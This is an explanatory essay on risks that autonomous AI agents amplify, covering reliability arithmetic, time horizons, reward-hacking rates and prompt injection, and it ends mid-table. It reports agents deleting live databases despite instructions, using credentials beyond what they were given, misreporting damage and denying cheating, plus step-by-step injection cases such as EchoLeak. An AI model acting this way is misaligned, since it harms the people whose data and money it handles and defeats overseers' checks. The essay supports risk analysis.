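# Generative AI risks that autonomous agents amplify, and how regulators track new ones

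## What changes when a generative model can act?

Generative AI models produce text, images, sound or code in response to a request. The familiar form is the chatbot, which answers a person's questions and leaves any further action to them. An AI agent is a system that uses an AI model to plan steps, operate other software and act towards a goal with limited supervision. For example, an agent can send a shop's customer a refund rather than just explain the refund policy, as a chatbot would.

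In March 2026 the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) published *The Future of Agentic AI*, a foresight paper and not a statement of policy. The DRCF consists of four UK regulators: the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, and Ofcom, the communications regulator. In the paper's summary, the DRCF writes that AI agents "could amplify existing generative AI risks and introduce new ones". The sentence comes from a passage on cybersecurity, but the DRCF makes similarly hedged remarks about data protection and consumers.

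The four regulators describe an imaginary retailer to show why agents concern all of them. Its customer assistant recommends products, handles complaints, books deliveries, applies loyalty discounts, places and changes orders, and issues refunds and vouchers, all within preset policies and spending limits. It can read customer profiles and purchase histories, and it connects to payment processors, couriers, insurers, credit reference agencies, and other agents that adjust prices and stock. If the assistant offers credit, the ICO may ask whether a human was meaningfully involved in the decision. If it recommends insurance, FCA rules may apply. If it searches several websites for an out-of-stock item, Ofcom might have to treat it as a search service. The CMA would take an interest if customers could not get their refunds.

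### Inside the loop

Suppose a customer writes that a kettle arrived cracked and asks for another. (The example is invented, but the tools come from the DRCF's paper.) The message and the retailer's standing instructions give the assistant its goal. The model then drafts a plan to find the order, check the returns policy, see whether the kettle is in stock, and arrange a replacement or a refund.

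The model still only produces text, but the text it writes next is a tool call, a short structured request such as an order lookup. Ordinary software around the model, which engineers call scaffolding, runs the request against the retailer's order system and adds the result to the model's input. This record of requests and results serves as the assistant's short-term memory, and the scaffolding may also save some of it in a database for the customer's next visit. The model reads the updated record and picks the next step. If the kettle is out of stock, the next tool call goes to the payment system and moves money. The loop repeats until the assistant reaches the goal or has to hand the case to a person because it hit a limit, such as a refund above its spending threshold.

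This loop doesn't require a better model than the chatbot's. The agent differs because it is connected to the payment system and has permission to use it. Such connections have also become easier to build, because developers now share standards for linking models to tools, such as the Model Context Protocol. The DRCF therefore does not count a system as an agent just because it can look things up, as many chatbots do when they search the web. An agent also uses what it finds to choose and carry out further steps.

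Each pass also brings in text that someone else wrote, such as a product review or a courier's note, and the model has to work from it.

### The harms that were already there

Six harms of generative AI serve as the baseline. None of them needs an agent.

- False output: the model presents an untrue statement as fact, which people in the field call a hallucination. Air Canada was liable after its chatbot gave a passenger bad advice.
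- Data leakage: the model reveals personal or confidential information to someone who has no right to it.
- Hijacking by hidden instructions, or prompt injection: an attacker plants commands in content that the model reads, and the model follows them as if its user had given them.
- Misuse: a person gets the model's help with something harmful, such as a fraud tailored to its victim.
- Manipulation: the output steers someone towards a choice that serves somebody else's interests.
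- Unfair treatment: the system gives some people worse prices, access or opportunities on the strength of inferences about them.

### What "amplify" can mean

The DRCF does not define "amplify", and the word could cover almost anything. The split used here is home-made bookkeeping, with no claim to be a finding of the DRCF or of anyone else. It treats the harm to expect over some period as a product of four factors:

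expected harm = number of actions × chance that an action fails × severity of a failure × chance that nobody catches it in time

An agent amplifies a harm when it raises this product above its value for a chatbot doing the same job. In an invented example, the retailer's old chatbot gives 10,000 answers a day and gets the refund rules wrong in one answer out of 200. The customer or a member of staff catches nine in ten of these errors before any money moves, and each uncaught error costs £20, so the expected loss is £100 a day. When the retailer lets the system act, each conversation involves four actions instead of one answer, and half of the errors go uncaught because nobody reads them before they take effect. The error rate and the cost per uncaught error stay the same, but the expected loss rises to £2,000 a day, twenty times as much.

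The factors can also fall. An assistant that checks the order system may make fewer mistakes than a chatbot that guesses, and a spending limit caps the damage from any single refund. The claim that agents amplify risk therefore needs evidence for each harm.

For the retail assistant, different harms affect different factors. A data leak becomes more severe because the assistant can read purchase histories and pass details to couriers and insurers. Hijacking does too, because a hidden instruction that once produced a strange reply could now produce a voucher. A dishonest customer can try one refund story after another with almost no effort, which raises the number of attempts. Manipulation and unfair discounts are mainly hard to detect, since no shopper sees the offers that other shoppers get. What counts as catching a harm "in time" also depends on the action. The retailer can recover a mistaken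 refund afterwards, perhaps with some embarrassment, but it has to stop a home address from reaching a stranger beforehand because it cannot undo the disclosure.

The multiplication gives only a rough estimate. Its factors affect each other, because a member of staff who has to check four times as many actions will probably check each one less carefully. An average severity also hides a rare failure that matters more than all the others combined. And the formula cannot be applied to a harm with no chatbot counterpart, because there is no baseline to multiply. For example, the retailer's pricing agent and a competitor's might both settle on high prices without anyone telling them to. This would be a new risk in the DRCF's sense and would need its own evidence.

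### Who is watching: levels of autonomy

How many errors someone catches depends a good deal on how much the agent does alone. The DRCF sorts AI systems into five levels of autonomy, an idea it credits to *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025). The DRCF's labels describe the system, but the essay has a different set of five levels, with labels that describe the user.

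| Level | The system's role, in the DRCF scale | The user's role, in Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tool: does only what someone asks in the moment, without memory or outside actions | Operator: plans and decides, with the agent's help on demand |
| 2 | Assistant: plans a few steps and uses approved tools, but leaves execution to the user | Collaborator: shares the planning and the work with the agent |
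| 3 | Operator: handles a bounded workflow from start to finish once a user authorises it | Consultant: gives feedback and direction while the agent leads |
| 4 | Collaborator: starts and coordinates work, but needs approval for high-impact decisions | Approver: steps in when the agent is stuck or wants to do something consequential |
| 5 | Autonomous actor: makes decisions, manages resources and improves itself with little help | Observer: can read the logs and press an emergency off-switch |

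The entries in each row have little in common besides their number. An "operator" is a fairly independent machine in one column and a human in full control in the other, and "collaborator" shifts in the same way. (OpenAI also sold an agent called Operator, which Feng and colleagues put at level 2.) *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a later compendium, lists another scale, in which the "consultant" is the AI and contributes only when a human calls on it. A report that a company runs a "level 3 agent" is therefore ambiguous unless it names the scale.

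On the DRCF's ladder, memory, initiative and tool use grow together with independence, so a more capable system is also more autonomous. Feng and colleagues disagree, arguing that autonomy is a design decision, separate from both capability and what they call agency, roughly the range of things a system can do. A program that runs all day unsupervised but can only call a calculator has high autonomy and low agency, while a system that has many tools but keeps asking its user for feedback has high agency and low autonomy.

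Separating tools and permissions from autonomy seems the more useful of the two distinctions for tracking risk, because each affects a different risk factor. The retail assistant's tools and permissions largely determine how bad a failure can get, while its autonomy determines whether anyone can step in to stop it. The retailer could keep the same model and tools and either require staff to approve every refund or let the assistant issue refunds without approval.

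The user-centred scale has a single user, which fits the example awkwardly. Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the initial request, here the shopper. But the shopper should not be approving refunds out of the retailer's money. The approver, if there is one, works for the retailer, and the scale has no obvious place for both the shopper and the approver.

Requiring users to approve an agent's actions also does little to catch errors if they approve without thinking. The web edition of *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* raises the question of how to prevent "meaningless rubber stamping" by users who have stopped paying attention. The DRCF has a similar worry about "consent fatigue".

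### How much agents do at the end of 2026

In March 2026 the DRCF placed most practical deployments at its assistant and operator levels. It mentions customer-support systems that sort requests before a human takes over, and agents that process expense claims. The insurer Allianz uses seven specialised agents to process a single claim for spoiled food. The CMA has its own agent to look for drip pricing, the practice of revealing fees late in a purchase. These examples show that agents are in ordinary commercial use, but not how common they are.

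The DRCF also called its top two levels largely theoretical. But by November, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page described a model that runs loosely specified engineering work for days and coordinates hundreds of subordinate agents, sometimes more than a thousand. At least in software, this looks a lot like the DRCF's "collaborator".

For paid work more broadly, the most direct measure is the *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025). It contains 240 projects, most of them from freelancers on Upwork, in fields such as architecture, animation, product design and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours. An agent receives the client's brief and files. Human evaluators compare its work with the professional's and judge whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. In October 2025, the best agent's automation rate, the share of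 projects on which it did at least as well as the professional, was 2.5%.

Within eight months, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* put the best rate at 15.8%, for Claude Fable 5. Anthropic released the next major upgrade in November 2026 (*Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Anthropic's published benchmark table lists 41.3% for Fable 5.2 at high effort, 17.9% for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

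Better models explain only part of the rise. The Center for AI Safety gave its agents up to 24 hours per project, a desktop with more than 30 professional applications, and a second agent that criticised the work and sent it back for revision. This setup makes it harder to isolate improvements in the models themselves, but that matters less for assessing risk, because companies that deploy agents can use better scaffolding too.

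The index scores whole projects rather than single actions, so 41.3% is not the chance that the retail assistant gets a refund right. Mazeika and colleagues also left out work that requires dealing with people, which is most of what the assistant does. Length is a poor guide to difficulty in these projects. The Center for AI Safety found that success did not fall on projects that took humans longer, so time horizons, the measure that the evaluator METR applies mainly to software tasks, fit this kind of work poorly. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, add that the projects are well defined and fairly self-contained, so even a high score would not mean that agents could take over whole jobs.

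Epoch AI, the research organisation where Brand and Burnham work, has also tried agents on its own staff's tasks, including graphic design and research planning. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported in October that the best models earned 65% of the marks on average. A follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), tested six models, including the two in its title, and found that none met Epoch's standard for employees.

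Agents are good enough to be worth using but still fail often, so it is important to catch their failures. One project in the Remote Labor Index asked for a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture, but it had used an image generator to make it. The 3D model supposedly shown in the picture was crude and malformed, which a client would have discovered only by opening that file. The Center for AI Safety also built an automated judge to see whether it could replace the human evaluators. The judge ranked the models in roughly the right order, but it passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while humans passed 6.25%.

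## How do agents turn occasional mistakes into harm at scale?

A chatbot that gets one answer in a hundred wrong gives one bad answer per hundred questions. An agent with the same error rate can do far worse, because one job takes it many steps and a single bad step may spoil the job. If each step goes wrong with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that a task of n steps contains at least one error is

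1 − (1 − p)^n

If an agent has a 1% chance of making an error at each step, and errors are independent, about 63% of 100-step tasks will contain at least one error (1 − 0.99^100). A check that catches nine in ten errors before they take effect lowers the error rate to 0.1% per step, but about 10% of tasks will still contain an error. For 99% of tasks to be free of errors, the rate after checks would have to be about one in 10,000 steps.

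The formula assumes that agents never repair a mistake, that mistakes are unrelated, and that they all matter equally. All three assumptions are wrong, and correcting them doesn't always change the result in the same direction.

Agents can fix some of their own mistakes. A coding agent that sees its program crash can rewrite the faulty line, losing only a little time. Suppose a job takes 2,000 tool calls and an agent finishes it correctly half the time (both numbers are invented). Then an error that ruins the job can happen only about once in 2,900 calls. Models seem unlikely to be that accurate at the first attempt, so the agent must be fixing many of its mistakes or making many that don't matter. The retail assistant in the DRCF's example would find its mistakes harder to notice, because the payment system processes a refund of the wrong amount like any other refund.

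Mistakes also share causes. If the assistant has misunderstood the returns policy for kettles, it will get every kettle return wrong and perhaps everything else right. Fewer tasks then contain an error than the formula predicts, but the errors come in batches, and running the task again doesn't help. METR's test data, in which the same agent attempts the same task several times, offers some evidence of this. If the attempts were independent, about 60% of these sets would be all successes or all failures. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) reports that 83% are. Shared causes also weaken the usual remedy, which is to have a second copy of the model check the first one's work. Suppose the checker shares the misreadings behind half of the errors and never notices those, but catches 90% of the rest. Then 42% of the 100-step tasks contain an error, compared with 10% if it caught 90%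 of all errors.

A few errors can't be undone. If one error in a hundred is of this kind, about 1% of the 100-step tasks will include one. A retailer that runs a thousand such tasks a day will have about ten irreversible errors a day, no matter how good the agent is at noticing its mistakes afterwards.

### How long a task can an agent finish?

Counting steps is awkward because agents divide up the same job differently. METR instead measures a task by how long it takes a skilled human. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the task length at which METR predicts the agent will succeed half the time. To estimate it, METR runs the agent on tasks of many lengths, fits a curve in which the success rate falls as tasks get longer, and finds where the curve crosses 50%. The horizon is measured in human working time, and the agent may need much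 less.

In early 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour, and it had been doubling every seven months. In METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The doubling time is now about 3.6 months.

Half the time is a low standard for anything involving other people's money. How much shorter must a task be before an agent gets it right four times in five, or 99 times in 100? Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a very simple answer. Suppose the agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human task time, however far it has got. Success then decays with task length in the way that a radioactive substance decays with time, and the 50% horizon is the agent's half-life.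 A task twice as long has the square of the success probability. The horizon for any success rate q follows from the one for 50%:

horizon at q = horizon at 50% × ln(q) / ln(0.5)

The multiplier is 0.32 for 80% reliability and about 1/70 for 99%. An agent with a 27-hour horizon would be 80% reliable on tasks of up to 8.7 hours and 99% reliable on tasks of up to 23 minutes. If the horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months, the 80% horizon would reach 27 hours after about six months and the 99% horizon after about 22 months.

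METR's 80% horizons are shorter than Ord's formula predicts. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which has a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, the formula predicts 19 minutes at 80%, and METR measured 15. Ord considered that close enough, given the noise. The gap is larger for GPT-5. METR's figures, which tdo (2025) quotes in *tdko's Shortform*, were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, while the formula predicts 44 minutes at 80%.

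Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* dropped the assumption of a constant failure rate in February 2026. A new analysis had fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull, whose shape parameter k equals 1 if the failure rate is constant and is below 1 if it falls. Every model had a k below 1, mostly around 0.6. Compared with a constant rate, a falling rate with the same 50% horizon means more success on very long tasks but less on short ones, which is a drawback for anyone who wants high reliability. The table applies several curves to a 27-hour horizon. Apart from the horizon itself, its numbers are extrapolations, not METR measurements.

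| Assumed curve | Task length at 80% success | Task length at 99% success |
|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 8.7 hours | 23 minutes |
| METR's type of curve, 80% horizon a quarter of the 50% horizon (roughly Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | 6.8 hours | 16 minutes |
| METR's type of curve, with GPT-5's ratio | 4.9 hours | 6 minutes |
| Weibull, k = 0.6 | 4.1 hours | under 90 seconds |

The estimates in the 80% column vary by a factor of about two, and those in the 99% column by more than fifteen. METR's type of curve and the Weibull fit the data about equally well, so we can't tell from the data which is right, and Ord calls the 99% horizons "deeply uncertain". This uncertainty matters because 99% is closer to the reliability a retailer would want from a refund system.

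It is tempting to read the falling failure rate as agents getting steadier as they go. Zhao shows that the curve can't support this. If every task had a constant failure rate but some tasks were harder per minute than others, the hard ones would fail early, the easy ones would survive, and the combined curve would look just the same. (Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote to the original essay.)

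Zhao also tested whether the same steps get harder when they are part of a longer task. A small open model, Qwen3-8B, did chains of simple arithmetic in which a program could check every step. In the first of four experiments, the model got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, and in 573 of 800 when the task continued to step 48. On gpt-oss-20b, a small model from OpenAI, the drop was 31.5 percentage points for chains of 48 and 96 steps. The longer lists of numbers in the input seem to explain the largest part of the drop. Small models doing artificial arithmetic are quite different from a retail assistant, but the result undermines another assumption in the simple formula, that p stays the same as n grows.

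The trend in AI time horizons looks more reliable than the 27-hour estimate itself. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis with the uncertainty about human completion times included. The doubling times changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The 27-hour estimate could then be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. Equal multiples of time also don't represent equal amounts of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, so going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

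Messy real work also seems to be much harder for agents than benchmark tasks of the same length. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared METR-style estimates of the task length agents can handle at 80% success with data from OpenAI and Google about AI use inside the two companies. The estimates were 33 times the length found at OpenAI and 41 times the length found at Google. Naam derived the estimates from a general capability index rather than METR's tests of the same models, so the exact ratios are uncertain, but gaps this large still suggest a real difference in difficulty.

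Agents that can complete longer tasks may not fail less often per task, because companies may assign longer jobs as fast as the models improve. Each job would then fail about as often as before, and more could go wrong in it.

### From a false statement to a wrong refund

One error can also cause the next, because an agent works from a record of its own earlier steps.

In the earlier invented example, suppose the customer with the cracked kettle has bought two kettles in the past year, one for £35 and one for £90, and the message doesn't say which one arrived cracked. The order lookup returns both, but the model writes in its record that the customer has reported a fault in the £90 kettle. This is a hallucination, but no money has moved yet.

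The assistant's next tool call refunds £90. The payment system confirms that the order exists, that nobody has already refunded it and that the amount is below the assistant's limit. The assistant then books a courier to collect the £90 kettle, marks it as faulty in the stock system and saves a note to the customer's profile. None of these later steps adds a new mistake, because each would be reasonable if the kettle were the £90 one.

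This is a cascading error, and it is hard to spot from the retailer's own records. The fault report, refund, courier booking and profile note all agree because they all come from one sentence, so an employee who compares them will find nothing wrong. Correcting the sentence before the refund would have taken one question to the customer. Afterwards, someone has to recover the money, cancel the courier, fix the stock record and find the note. If they miss the note, the assistant will treat it as fact on the customer's next visit.

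The DRCF lists cascading hallucinations among the ICO's concerns about accuracy. It also points to speed: an agent that compares offers, accepts the terms and pays almost at the same moment is difficult for its user to follow. (Errors can pass from one agent to another as well, which makes them harder still to trace.)

### Two deleted databases

Replit sells an agent that writes and runs software from plain-language requests. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an application with it and posting about it on X. The agent could write directly to the live database, and Replit did not yet keep a separate one for development. Lemkin had declared a freeze and told the agent to change nothing without permission. It ran a destructive command anyway and wiped the records of about 1,200 executives and about as many companies. It then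 reported that a rollback was impossible, but Lemkin tried one and it worked. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and said the company would separate development databases from live ones.

In April 2026 PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms, lost its production database in about nine seconds. According to its founder, Jer Crane, the coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in a staging environment, a test copy of the system. When it ran into a problem with its credentials, it found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud host. PocketOS had created the token for managing web domains, but it also allowed deletions. The volume held the live data, and the backups were stored with it. The newest other copy was three months old, so Crane's team started reconstructing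 bookings from payment records, calendars and e-mails. Railway later recovered the data.

In both cases the model's mistake was fairly ordinary. People also run the wrong command, or assume they are in the test system when they aren't. The mistakes were damaging because the agent had the power to delete live data, and at PocketOS nobody had meant to give it that power. An agent's real permissions include every key it can find. The losses were smaller than they first looked because somebody else had a working copy, which neither agent had checked before acting.

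In each case, the loss became public because a founder was angry enough to write about it. The two accounts show that such losses happen with commercial products, but not how often, because people don't report the times an agent deletes the right file.

Replit's agent also gave a false account of the damage. Its wrong statement about a rollback may have been an ordinary hallucination. But agents sometimes reach their goals by means they should recognize as illegitimate, and researchers can count these cases.

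### How often do agents cheat?

Researchers call it reward hacking when an agent satisfies the measure of success without doing the work. The floor plan with the attractive generated picture and the malformed 3D model comes close to this. Reward hacking adds more risk than an ordinary error that does the same harm, because the result looks like success and checks are more likely to miss the problem.

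The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker puts agents through 25 scenarios and reports the share of runs in which they cheated, averaged over the scenarios. Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that they don't end up in training data. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios use 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer and crossing a boundary that the agent should have respected. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of software components deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using, then finished without filing a report. This happened in a test, but it resembles what happened to PocketOS.

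Cheating rates differ widely between models. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (InternetUA, 2026) reports rates of 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Choosing a model is evidently one of a deployer's larger safety decisions.

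Tests of hacking skills show higher rates of cheating. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 security challenges under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 runs individually. With the ordinary instructions, 37.1% of the passes involved cheating, typically by looking up a published solution or reading the answer out of the test infrastructure. Excluding those passes lowered the average pass rate from 41.5% to 26.1%. Kouremetis then told the models to solve the challenges legitimately, and finally listed the forbidden methods and threatened automatic failure. The cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. However, eight models still passed some challenges by cheating under the strictest instructions, and for four models the instructions sometimes increased cheating.

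Asking an agent afterwards whether it cheated is a weak safeguard. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that five leading models all cheated when the UK's AI Security Institute tested them on security tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked.

These percentages measure how often agents cheat in situations that test designers chose because a shortcut exists and is tempting. Most refunds don't offer one. To estimate how often an agent will cheat in everyday work, a deployer would have to multiply the cheating rate by how often a shortcut is available, and nobody seems to have measured the second number. If one job in 50 offered a shortcut and the agent did 10,000 jobs a day, it would cheat on about eight jobs a day at Gray Swan's 4.1%, and about 126 at 62.8%. The averages also don't show where the cheating happens. An agent that cheated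 every time in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4%, and it might be safe or unusable depending on whether the deployer's work resembles that scenario.

Some people take the rates as a sign of broader problems, as in the headline of Cawley's report *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (2026). This view has a little support. InternetUA mentions an Anthropic study from August 2026 in which models that had learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misbehaviour. It also describes an incident in July, when a group of OpenAI's agents got out of a controlled test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for the answers to a security test. In that case the cheating itself harmed a company that had nothing to do with the test. But it is still a guess that a model with a low score on Gray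 Swan's scenarios will behave well in a high-stakes setting, or that one with a high score will behave badly.

### Would a person catch it?

A natural safeguard is for a human to review an agent's actions before they take effect. The DRCF wants clear thresholds at which an agent must stop and ask for approval. The reviewer is the check in the opening arithmetic, so the question is whether people catch anything close to 90% of mistakes.

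In older and calmer settings, reviewers often miss mistakes. In a 1999 experiment by Raymond Panko, who studies spreadsheet errors, people who knew that a spreadsheet contained errors found 63% of the ones he had planted when working alone and 83% in groups of three. Even if reviewers of agents did equally well, 31% of the 100-step tasks would still contain an error with one reviewer, and 16% with three.

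Reviewers who see the same request all day have less reason to look closely at each one. Software that warns doctors about dangerous prescriptions has had this problem for decades. Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues reviewed the research in 2006 and found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. Many of the overrides were justified because the alerts were irrelevant, but people who see many irrelevant alerts learn to click them away.

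The best figures for agents come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users approved 93% of its permission requests. Most of the requests were presumably fine, so this doesn't prove that users were careless, but Anthropic saw it as a sign of approval fatigue and built an automated classifier to make many of the decisions. The classifier missed 17% of a small set of real cases in which an agent had overstepped. An earlier Anthropic study had found that experienced users let the agent run without approvals in over 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for new users, but also interrupted it more often. Experienced users may therefore not be paying less attention overall, and seem to have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in, which works for reversible errors but not for one like deleting a database.

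Careful review after the fact can also miss cheating. Before Kouremetis's audit, the US standards agency NIST had found cheating in 0.3% of the logs from the same family of security challenges, and another study had found it in 3.4% of successful runs. The models and logs were different, so the gap between these figures and 37.1% can't all be attributed to cheating that earlier reviewers missed. But it is a reason to be cautious about any low figure that comes from a quick look at the logs.

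Reviewing every step also takes a lot of staff time. At 20 seconds a step, a thousand 100-step tasks a day would take about 556 hours to review, or some 70 full-time staff, and the retailer might as well process the refunds by hand. Human review seems defensible if people check only the two steps in each task that move money or delete something. That takes about 11 hours a day, and reviewers see far fewer requests, each of which deserves a look.

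An instruction to stop only works if the software enforces it. Lemkin had given the freeze instruction only in conversation, and the agent still had the access it needed to break it. Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, had a similar experience in February 2026 with OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent. Yue had asked it to suggest which e-mails to delete and to wait for confirmation. The inbox was so large that the agent had to summarize its record to keep working, and the summary left out the instruction to wait. The agent began deleting e-mails. Yue sent messages from a phone telling it to stop, but they had no effect, and Yue had to run to the computer to shut it down.

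## Why do agents make data leaks and hijacking more likely?

An owner's instructions can disappear from an agent's record, as happened to Yue, and a stranger can add instructions to it through prompt injection. The term dates from 2022, when a hijacked chatbot could do little more than embarrass the company that ran it.

Websites have long had a similar weakness, called SQL injection. An attacker types a database command into a form that asks for, say, a surname, and the database runs it. Developers can prevent this by sending the command and the contents of the form separately, so the database never runs the contents. In December 2025 David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explained in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* why language models have no equivalent fix. A model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and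 the text of an e-mail as one sequence of tokens, the word fragments it works with, and predicts the next token. Developers can label the e-mail as data and train the model to ignore commands inside the label. But the label is only more tokens, and the training makes the model less likely to obey those commands without ruling it out.

People ask agents to carry out a colleague's e-mailed request or to fix a program as a bug report describes, so a flat ban on following instructions in such text wouldn't suit them. The model has to identify which instructions its user would endorse, and an attacker can write text that causes it to make a mistake.

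Security engineers have long used the term "confused deputy" for a program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into misusing its own. They can usually fix such a program, but David C regards language models as "inherently confusable" and thinks they may be the wrong choice for any system that can't tolerate the remaining risk.

### One e-mail, from arrival to leak

Suppose a manager at the retailer has an agent that can search the company mailbox, read e-mail and send it. An attacker sends a message that looks like a supplier's newsletter but contains instructions, hidden from human readers, to send recent correspondence about prices to an outside address. The attacker needs no password, and the manager doesn't have to open the message.

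The next morning the manager asks for a summary of the inbox. The scaffolding fetches the new messages, including the newsletter, and adds them to the model's input. If the attack works, the model's next two tool calls search for correspondence about prices and send it. The mail server accepts the e-mail because the account has permission to send e-mail. The model then writes an accurate summary that lists the newsletter as a newsletter.

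The agent can search and send, so this failure is more severe than it would be in a chatbot, and the manager is less likely to catch it because the summary looks normal. The agent also reads everything that arrives, which gives attackers more chances. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 points out that an attacker can send one e-mail to a thousand inboxes without choosing a victim.

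In June 2025 the security company Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a similar flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, a widely used assistant that answers employees' questions from their company's e-mails and documents. An attacker only had to send an employee an e-mail containing hidden instructions. When the employee later asked Copilot about a related subject, it would retrieve that e-mail together with internal material and follow the instructions, writing confidential information into the web address of an image. The employee's browser would load the image automatically, delivering the information to the attacker, so Copilot didn't need permission to send anything. Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity, fixed it on its own servers and said that no customers had been affected.

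Six months later, OpenAI had to update its browser agent, Atlas, after its own testers found a new class of prompt injection. The company expected the problem to persist, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security as ChatGPT Atlas Faces Ongoing Prompt Injection Threats* (2025).

### Permissions, memory and software accounts

In May 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US, jointly issued the Australian Signals Directorate's guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. It sorts the risks into privilege, design and configuration, behaviour, structure, and accountability. Privilege comes first because an agent's permissions limit how much damage a hijacking or an ordinary mistake can do.

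In one of the agencies' invented scenarios, an organisation gives its purchasing agent broad access to finance systems, e-mail and contracts so that it can work smoothly, and never reviews that access. An attacker who compromises a minor tool the agent uses can then change contracts and approve payments through the agent. No alert goes off because the logs show only normal activity by a trusted agent.

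Memory makes an agent's later actions more likely to fail. If injected text in an e-mail causes an agent to save a false note, such as a new bank account for a supplier, every later task that uses the note will go wrong, even if the agent never rereads the e-mail. The failure is also harder to catch, because the cause may be weeks old by the time the agent sends a payment.

Accounts that belong to software mainly make misuse harder to notice. An employee may spot a login from a strange place or a message in the sent folder that they never wrote. An agent's account has no such daily user to notice these signs, and activity at three in the morning is normal for it. Access often requires only a secret key or token, so anyone who copies it can act as the agent.

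In August 2025, attackers used stolen tokens from Drift, an AI chat agent sold by Salesloft, to copy data from the Salesforce customer databases of Salesloft's clients. Google's security researchers estimated that more than 700 organisations were potentially affected. The tokens gave the attackers the same access as Drift, so they didn't have to trick a model. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want each agent to have its own identity, with credentials that expire when the job is done.

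### How often do injections succeed?

The largest samples of attacks come from public competitions in which volunteers attack models for prizes. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one with almost 2,000 participants, 22 models and about 1.8 million attempts. Attacks hidden in third-party content succeeded 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly to the model. For attacks meant to trigger a forbidden action, the rates were 36.8% and 4.2%. The roughly 62,000 successes are only 3.4% of 1.8 million, so these percentages can't be shares of all attempts, and the comparison between the two routes is more informative than either number.

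*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gave participants a harder task, which in most scenarios was to make the agent carry out a harmful action and then write a final reply that gave no sign of it. In one scenario, the agent checks for urgent e-mails, and the attack makes it mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 3.2% succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A single template, with small changes, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Attacks that worked on Opus 4.5 also worked on each of the other models between 44% and 81% of the time.

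Participants could read the conversation before the attack and knew which action to trigger. A real attacker would usually know less, so Dziemian and colleagues treat their rates as an upper bound for a single exchange rather than a forecast.

Laboratories also run their own tests. The table combines figures from Anthropic, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and, for Claude Opus 4.6, VentureBeat. The last four rows use a benchmark that Gray Swan built from successful competition attacks. These rows show the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds, averaged over the scenarios.

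| Model and setting | Attempts allowed | Defences | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, browser (late 2025) | 100 per environment, rate per attack | None beyond the model | 8.0% |
| Same | Same | Improved safeguards | 1.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical desktop (February 2026) | 1 | None beyond the model | 17.8% |
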